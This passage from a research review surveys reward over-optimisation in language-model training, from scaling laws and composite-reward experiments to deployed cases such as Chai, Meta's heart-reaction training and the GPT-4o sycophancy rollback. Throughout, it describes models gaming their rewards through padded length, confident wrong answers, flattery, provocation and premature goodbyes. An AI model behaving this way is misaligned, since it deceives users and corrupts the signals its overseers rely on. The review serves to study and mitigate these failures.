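R is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast optimisation improves the replies, and β how fast the improvement wears off. The formulas determine where R peaks.

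| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 replies. It returns to zero when d is 4, which would take about 24 million replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

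Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the distance and the height of the peak. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons improved the result, but going over the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

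Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the replies.

The researchers also tested the KL penalty. At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer still needs a measure of true quality to choose the penalty's strength, just as they would to choose when to stop training.

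A limit on KL divergence set for one method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain in gold score.

Another remedy is to refresh the reward model with new labels on the current policy's replies, as the InstructGPT recipe allows. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit without testing it. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and if α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by

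β · d · ln k

When β is 0.25 and d is 4, four stages add about 1.4 to the gold score. Each doubling of the number of stages adds as much as the previous one, so the benefit of each extra round of labelling shrinks quickly.

### More comparisons and more scorers

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one with newer models. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach:

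peak gain = a + b · √(ln M)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) fitted about equally well. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. On the fitted curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

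The slow growth persisted when the researchers added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Their mathematical model also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of M. But they selected or reweighted replies from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt and didn't train any policy, so their results can't show what a policy might learn to write over thousands of updates.

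Developers can also train several scorers and combine them cautiously, for example by using the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the scorers disagree. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), which they cite, concludes that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This limit is to be expected, since scorers trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors.

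### Proxy points for two automatic scores

The experiments above used a single learned reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied a composite reward for a dialogue model, and believed theirs was the first study of over-optimisation in composites. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection, using two automatic scores:

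- METEOR compares the model's reply with the reply in the collection, by matching words, synonyms and phrasing.
- The intent score measures whether both replies have the same purpose. A classifier assigns each to a category such as informing, asking or directing.

The stand-in for true quality was the average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity. No people rated the replies.

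The researchers first trained policies on one score at a time, without a KL penalty, and repeated each experiment five times. For both scores, the evaluation measure rose and then fell while the trained score kept rising. They use the term "proxy point" for the value of the trained score at which the evaluation measure starts to fall. A developer training on METEOR alone, for example, would want to stop once METEOR reached its proxy point.

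Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the evaluation measure against METEOR and intent together and fitted a smooth surface to the results. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, so those points can't simply be reused when training on both scores.

An invented formula shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the gains in the two scores, and let true quality be

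V = 2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy

With y at zero, quality peaks at x = 1, where V is 1. The same holds for y when x is zero. The last term, −xy, means that raising one score makes further gains in the other less valuable, perhaps because both push the policy towards the same stock phrases. Raising both scores to 1 therefore gives a quality of 1, the same as raising just one of them to 1. The best combination is x = y = 0.67, where V is 1.33. If the last term were +xy, raising one score would make gains in the other more valuable, and the best combination would be x = y = 2.

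Early stopping is also harder with a composite. One component may pass its proxy point while another is still far below its own, so no single stopping time suits both. The researchers therefore gave each score a target instead of a fixed weight. One version of their method is

maximise −KL( π ‖ π_ref ) subject to E[METEOR] = θ_M and E[intent] = θ_I

where θ_M and θ_I are the proxy points from the surface. The policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each score to its target. Each score's weight in the reward is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises and falls during training like the price on compatibility described earlier. Here it can also become negative, so that training pushes METEOR back down if it overshoots its target. In another version, the scores only have to reach their targets, and a weight can't fall below zero. This is simpler to optimise, but METEOR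 could then drift past its proxy point as a side effect of training on intent.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each score within its useful range improved the evaluation measure. But the method requires knowing the proxy points, and finding them means querying the true measure. The researchers did this either by training several policies and fitting the surface, or by periodically evaluating a single policy during training and using a search procedure to choose the next targets. The second approach saves a lot of computation.

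In a real system, those queries would normally mean asking people to judge the policy's replies at intervals during training. The experiment doesn't show how well this works with human ratings, because its true measure was another average of automatic scores.

### Hacking caused by merging the scores

A composite reward can fail even when every component measures something useful. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this aggregation-induced reward hacking. With three equally weighted goals, a reply that meets only the first gets the same reward as one that meets only the third. Policies usually learn the easiest goals first. If nearly all the sampled replies then meet the easy goals and fail the hard one, the algorithm has few examples of success on the hard goal to learn from.

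Researchers observed over-optimisation in mathematics, with rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a limited length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9% because the policy had switched to short, wrong answers in the required format.

Such an answer earns 2 points, while a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long earns only 1, so the designer may have given correctness too little weight. But the policy also failed to maximise its reward, because a short, well-formatted correct answer would have earned 3.

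The remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Each score's weight is proportional to the product of three factors. The first is larger when the score's average lags behind those of the other scores, the second when the score varies widely relative to its average, and the third when the score has stopped improving. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three mathematics tests. DRBO is an earlier method that also adjusts the weights, and its row shows results for the more accurate version.

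| Method | Accuracy | Format score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP was the only one of these methods to make the model more accurate than it was before training. It did this partly by sacrificing format and length, and fixed weights have a higher plain average across the three columns. Whether AMRP's trade-off is an improvement depends on how much more the developer cares about correct answers than about format and length.

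Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. With a DeepSeek mathematics model, fixed weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6% with almost the same format and length scores. Yuan and colleagues also report gains in answering questions with citations and in open-ended tasks scored by learned reward models.

A dialogue policy could fail in a similar way by becoming fluent and staying on topic without ever answering the user. AMRP would respond by giving more weight to the lagging satisfaction score. This would help if that score measured whether the user got a real answer, but would worsen the problem if sympathy raised the score more easily than real answers did.

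### A judge that rewarded long, affirming replies

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (January 2026), Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman checked an LLM judge against human choices. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations. A judge of the same size compared each generated line with the real one and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for similar meaning and one for including all the information in the real line. The reward was the sum of the two scores. The researchers had also tried scoring intention and style, but dropped both because those scores agreed poorly with human raters.

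The experiments used two measures of progress separate from the reward. The first was the log-probability that the model gave to real human lines it hadn't trained on, where a value closer to zero is better. The second was a blind test in which two annotators compared a model's line with the real one for each of 100 conversations and chose the more natural and appropriate line. A model that imitated people perfectly would win about half the time.

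| Training | Judge's reward | Log-probability of real lines | Wins against real lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no written reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with written reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real lines | not used | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting real lines | not used | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's reward rose throughout training, but the trained models' replies lost every comparison with a real line. The replies were long and overly accommodating, full of needless affirmations and side details. Their length could have helped them score well on completeness, because a longer reply has more chances to include whatever the real line contained. Letting the model reason before replying raised the judge's score but made the model much worse at predicting human lines.

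The small judge and weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) made reward hacking fairly likely. The judge could see the real human reply, but that didn't prevent it.

The remedy that worked was to drop the judge and train on the probability of the real line. In the version with reasoning, the model writes a thought z after reading the conversation x, and training maximises

E[ ln p( y | x, z ) ]

where y is the real next line and the average is over the model's thoughts. The model becomes better at predicting y from each thought, and thoughts that make y more probable become more frequent. Its small lead over plain imitation in the human test could easily be chance, but the gap between either method and the judge-trained models could not.

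This remedy needs only recorded conversations, not ratings, and it suits a model meant to sound like the people recorded. But an assistant usually has to give better answers than the average person would, and predicting what people said doesn't teach it to do that.

### Echo-N1: accurate scorers that failed in training

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a companion chatbot from the company NatureSelect. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sum of an empathy reward and a reward for sounding human. They chose the scorers after comparing several in training.

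The researchers compared a scalar empathy scorer, which outputs a number directly like an ordinary reward model, with a generative one. The generative scorer is a language model that reasons in writing about the user's needs before it picks the better of two replies. For the human-likeness reward, the researchers compared a judge that was given only the reply with one that was also given the conversation.

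| Scorer | Accuracy on the developer's test set | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, scalar, 72 billion parameters | 98.0% | Replies soon grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, generative, 32 billion parameters | 93.3% | Reward rose steadily |
| Human-likeness, reply only | 90.8% | Natural-sounding replies that ignored logic |
| Human-likeness, reply and conversation | 89.5% | Usable |

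In both comparisons, training exploited the more accurate scorer. The empathy figures aren't fully comparable, because the generative scorer was marked correct only if it chose the right reply with the replies in both orders. But the judge that was given only the reply was also more accurate on a set of difficult examples, at 90.6% compared with 31.3%. Those examples came from a policy that had learned to fool an off-the-shelf language model used as a judge. The reply-only judge could recognise those tricks, but new ones still fooled it in training.

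The scalar scorer's weakness came from its training data. The preferred replies tended to be longer than the rejected ones, and a manual check confirmed that longer replies were often better. The scorer had learned to rely on length itself, and the policy exploited this within a few training steps with both GRPO and a related algorithm, DAPO.

Two changes made the scalar scorer harder to exploit:

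- With a reference-based reward, the scorer estimates the probability that the policy's reply is better than a fixed, good reply. Exploitation then began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000.
- With a discrete reward, the policy gets 1 if its reply beats the reference and 0 otherwise. This also delayed exploitation. A plausible reason is that a reply that already wins earns nothing more by becoming longer.

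Neither change was shown to end the problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generative scorers are more robust, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. They report that the generative scorer trained stably in combination with the human-likeness reward, and it also used reference replies and discrete rewards. Their evidence of stability is mostly the shape of the training curves, and a smooth rise in reward can't by itself rule out over-optimisation.

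### Penalties written during training

A developer can watch for hacks as they appear instead of trying to build a scorer without weaknesses. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested one such method, Dynalize, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). In their main experiment, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply as a mental health counsellor, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

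1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their rewards. It looks for bad habits in the replies that the reward model favours.
2. If it finds a new one, it writes a penalty with a short description. It can add at most one penalty each time.
3. A smaller judge model checks every reply against all current penalties. The reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
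4. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled replies triggers it any longer.

The process produced 20 penalties over 200 training steps. The penalised habits included stacked questions (asking two or more different things at once), long restatements of what the patient had just said, unrequested lectures on how a technique works, menus of options, and telling patients what they had realised before they had said so. Most of these habits are harmless in a single reply, but training on the reward model alone made them common. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the penalised habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

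Baldo and colleagues measured quality with MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6. They used 50 patient profiles and ten turns per conversation. "End" in the table means the average over checkpoints from the last 50 steps.

| Criterion | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
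| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while scores on every criterion fell. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point difference between the two methods. The penalties did better than early stopping would have, mostly by keeping replies natural, which is the quality they targeted most directly.

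The results in creative writing were similar. After training on a reward model alone, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 56.0, while the final score was 60.8 when training included penalties.

Only language models rated the replies in these comparisons. The model that wrote the penalties was also the main judge, which could have favoured the new method. The researchers had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and both preferred the version with penalties by at least as much as the main judge did. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but language models may all mark down habits that psychologists would accept. The penalties also override a reward based on psychologists' preferences, so it would be valuable to have psychologists check them.

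Baldo and colleagues tested whether a reward model that is given the whole conversation would score repetition lower without added penalties. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and was trained on the average reward over those replies. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and stacked questions and menus of options returned. With penalties, MindEval scores stayed high.

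They also retrained the reward model after adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, one reply had a high reward and no listed habit, while the other showed at least one. The reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on it, the reward and MindEval diverged again, and most of the habits that emerged were new. Adding penalties to the retrained reward model still gave better results than using it alone.

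## Evidence from systems in use

Crowdworkers, researchers and other language models judged most of the replies in the experiments so far, and few of these judges needed the answers. A company with a live product can instead measure what its users do, usually with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is larger than noise must come from the change. The result covers only the outcomes the company measured during the days or weeks of the test.

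An incident report describes a failure after release. It can reveal harm that nobody had thought to measure, but it has no comparison group, so its explanation of the cause depends on the company's own judgement.

### Predicting user scores for an Alexa chatbot, 2017

In 2017, university teams competed for Amazon's Alexa Prize by building chatbots that people talked to through Echo speakers. Users could score each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes the Montreal entry, which had 22 components that could each propose a reply and a policy that chose among the proposals.

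To train the policy on user satisfaction, the team built a reward model that predicted the user's score from 23 features. These included the length of the reply, the sentiment of the user's last message, signs of confusion, the number of turns so far, and another model's estimate of how crowdworkers would grade the reply. The team fitted the weights of this early composite reward to 3,255 conversations that users had scored.

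On 1,085 other conversations, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.19 with users' scores. The mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average. Serban and colleagues attribute these weak results to the small dataset and to other influences on users' scores, such as speech recognition errors and the user's mood.

Their first A/B test compared six policies, with about 200 users each.

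| How the policy chose replies | Average user score | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| Predicted crowdworker grade | 2.80 | 34.9 |
| Predicted user score | 2.74 | 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on real user scores | 2.86 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted user scores | 2.84 | 34.6 |
| Reinforcement learning in simulated conversations, on predicted crowdworker grades | 3.15 | 30.3 |

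Neither policy trained on predicted user scores beat the hand-written rule, which used a question-answering service when it could and stock templates otherwise. The margins of error, about 0.2, were too large to tell whether the trained policies were worse.

The winning policy did not keep its lead in two further tests against the policy trained on real user scores. It averaged 2.92 to the other's 3.06 in the first test and 3.06 to 3.03 in the second, and neither difference was significant. Serban and colleagues suggest that the users had changed, with fewer children taking part after the summer holidays. But the highest of six noisy averages also tends to overstate how good the winner is.

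The policy with the longest conversations in the first test got an average user score of 2.86, well below the winner. Serban and colleagues suspect that in some of its long conversations, frustrated users kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. But under four of the six policies, conversations of at least 40 turns got the highest average scores. All the averages exclude users who left without giving a score, and those users were probably less satisfied.

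### Chai: training a scorer on users' behaviour

Chai is an app on which people chat with AI characters for entertainment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used the app's logs to train a scorer without paid ratings. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. It normally generated four candidate replies, and the scorer, a much smaller model, selected the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling).

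The researchers tried two main signals: whether the user kept writing after a reply, and whether the user pressed a button to regenerate it. The scorer benefited more from extra data than from extra size. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added about 5.

According to the paper's abstract, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, but the largest increase in its results tables is 51%. A separate 30-day test measured retention, the share of new users who were still using the app on a given day. Each group had at least 10,000 users. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a scorer.

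| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users normally remained after 30 days, a gain of 30% would raise that to 13%.

Of the three scorers, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Conversation length can be measured in hours, while retention takes a month, but a developer who chose by length would have picked the worst scorer for retention. The system with the 30% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 17%, so the two headline figures come from different systems.

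The third scorer combined the two signals, counting a reply as good only if both events happened. It produced the best retention, but its lead over the scorer based on regeneration alone was 5.6 points, and each figure has a margin of error of 4.5 points. Combining the signals clearly beat predicting continuation alone, but it may not have beaten predicting regeneration alone.

Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave 84% of the rated messages the maximum of four stars, which left little to learn from. A scorer that predicted four-star ratings raised conversation length by 1.2%, well within the margin of error. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars raised it by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies may matter more than finding excellent ones.

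Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter. Retention is closer to what a company wants, but people may return to an app out of enjoyment, habit or loneliness, and the A/B test can't show which.

### What engagement signals encourage

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined how a chatbot's replies change when a scorer favours engagement. They used public logs containing 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot, dated August 2022 to January 2023. For each feedback signal, they trained a classifier and used it to pick the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones.

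GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for undesirable behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. The second column shows the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier (usual BlenderBot) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% |
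| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user writes at least 5 joyful words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that would keep the user talking did not improve the chatbot in the crowdworkers' judgement, and it made the chatbot more controversial, since provoking people is an effective way to get an answer. Choosing replies that would draw long responses from users produced replies that the crowdworkers preferred by a statistically significant margin. However, more of these replies were unfriendly, and Pang and colleagues note that a long message from a user may be a tirade.

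The signals based on positive sentiment and joy reduced both kinds of behaviour. Their own weakness is that the best reply to someone whose dog has just died is unlikely to produce joy. Pang and colleagues warn that discouraging controversial messages could also prevent serious conversations, for example about social injustice.

With every signal, the chatbot asked for information more often, in 41% to 60% of replies, up from 32.5%. This resembles the bot of Jaques and colleagues that asked a question in every turn. Users usually respond to a question, whether or not the chatbot needed to ask it.

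Pang and colleagues used logs of real conversations but didn't release the new versions to users. Their experiment therefore shows what kinds of replies each signal favours, but not how users would respond to them over several weeks.

### ByteDance's MORE: sales calls and customer service

Conversation length is a poor target for a customer service system, since a customer with a simple question usually wants a short exchange. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes MORE, a system that ByteDance tested in customer service and in sales calls for its Douyin app. Many of the conversations concerned coupons, credit limits and loans, so the replies had to be natural and get the customer's details right.

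When the researchers simply added a reward for correct reasoning to the rewards for good replies, training became less stable and both properties suffered. They therefore separated the two:

1. The model learns to recall and calculate with customers' details, such as the daily interest on a loan. A program checks these answers.
2. A frozen copy of this model becomes the reference in the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from losing what it has learned.
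3. The policy then trains on a composite reward for its replies. DeepSeek-R1, acting as a judge, scores properties such as naturalness, consistency with the customer's profile, coverage of the request and repetition. The reward also includes a ROUGE score.

The weights in the third step change during training. For each score, the algorithm calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model would raise that score fastest. It ranks the scores by the size of their gradients and sets

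λ_j = 1 − (rank_j − 1) / n

where n is the number of scores. With five scores, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Using ranks prevents one very large gradient from dominating. But a large gradient means only that a score is sensitive to changes in the model, so a score that is easy to exploit could get the highest weight.

Removing adaptive weights lowered the judge's average mark for naturalness from 1.65 to 0.97. This is weak evidence by itself because the training reward also included the judge's prompts. It is more reassuring that professional annotators rated the full system above three alternatives on 241 samples, and that the judge's marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with theirs.

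ByteDance then ran a 14-day A/B test in both services.

| Service | Existing system | Outcome | Change with MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales calls | Scripted dialogue | Same-day conversion, all users | +16.53% |
| Sales calls | Scripted dialogue | Same-day conversion, users who were reached | +30.09% |
| Customer service | Search through stored questions and answers | User satisfaction | +1.12% |
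| Customer service | Search through stored questions and answers | Conversations passed to human staff | −1.83% |

Conversion means that the user completed a transaction or other action in the app. The test is good evidence that the new system led to more conversions than the script. It provides little evidence about the composite reward, because the existing systems weren't language models trained in another way. A test of the weighting method would have to compare MORE with the same model trained on fixed weights.

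Another experiment randomly split one list of customers between MORE and human sales agents. MORE's conversion rate was about 89% of the agents' rate. Its increase over the rate for customers whom nobody contacted was about 60% of the agents' increase.

Together, these percentages imply that for every 100 conversions among customers called by people, there were 89 among those called by MORE and roughly 72 in an equally large group that got no call. Most of the buyers would have bought without a call, so the 60% figure is the fairer measure of how well the system sells.

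Neither figure measures whether the customers were better off. Someone who accepts a loan counts as a conversion whether they did so after a clear explanation or under pressure. Satisfaction is closer to the customer's interest, and the pop-up survey in customer service recorded a much smaller gain than the sales figures.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Users can also express approval directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a classifier to predict hearts, using a million examples in which they had raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%.

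They combined this score with helpfulness and safety rewards, both learned from annotators' comparisons, so training still relied on human raters. The helpfulness and safety weights were always 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. An A/B test then compared the three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
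|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Training clearly produced more of the reaction it rewarded. The significance calculation assumes that every prompt is independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. This matters little for the larger gain, but the 9.7% gain was only just significant even under that assumption.

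The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye too early. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, for example when a user typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

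The opposite happened with BlenderBot, where the engagement signals led to more questions. Combining hearts and conversation length in one score might partly cancel the two effects, but the score would still reward cheerfulness and provocation.

The experiment also bears on whether users prefer pleasing replies to ones that are good for them. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth may be much of what users want. But a heart can reflect real pleasure without being a good guide to whether the assistant should have agreed to a request. The classifier sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

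Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues tested whether their classifier could predict the effect of a new model. Across ten versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. The Alexa reward model's correlation of 0.19 is much lower partly because it was measured on single conversations rather than averages. None of the ten versions had been trained on the classifier's score, so the 0.95 doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

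The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The strongest version raised the overall share of replies with hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts made people stay, which a correlation can't establish, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

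Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the scores. This should stop repeated goodbyes if the helpfulness model scores them low.

Another Meta team gave users' signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because the team found users' signals noisy even after extensive filtering. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

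The team tried to predict five signals, including hearts, thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only two, whether the user continued within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples. Nie and colleagues regard using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem. Each A/B test compared whole versions that differed in many ways, so the gains can't be credited to any one reward. The company still found it worthwhile to pay annotators, even though it had vast amounts of behavioural data.

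### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to the company, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

In its first post on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

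OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, covering properties such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

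An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal rates a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal rates the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. The candid reply leads by 0.14 points if the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight and by 0.06 at 30%, but the flattering reply leads by 0.02 at 40%. Starting from 20%, two changes that each moved another 10% of the total weight to the thumbs signal would therefore look harmless when tested separately but cause flattery when combined. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

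The update passed most of the checks before release:

- Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, whose work was not yet part of the release process.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

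OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was probably accurate in showing that users liked the replies, at least at first. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they share a bias with the reward signal that the update added. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, training on clicks makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts clicks records this as an improvement. The expert testers were useful because they judged the replies by a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

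After the release, the company watched early usage and user feedback for two days. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. In the first post, OpenAI had said it was revising its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

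The episode shows that a composite reward can produce serious sycophancy in a major product and that a favourable A/B test doesn't rule this out. It doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI didn't report how the same update performed without it. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI published both posts within about a week of the release, too soon to show whether the new procedures worked.
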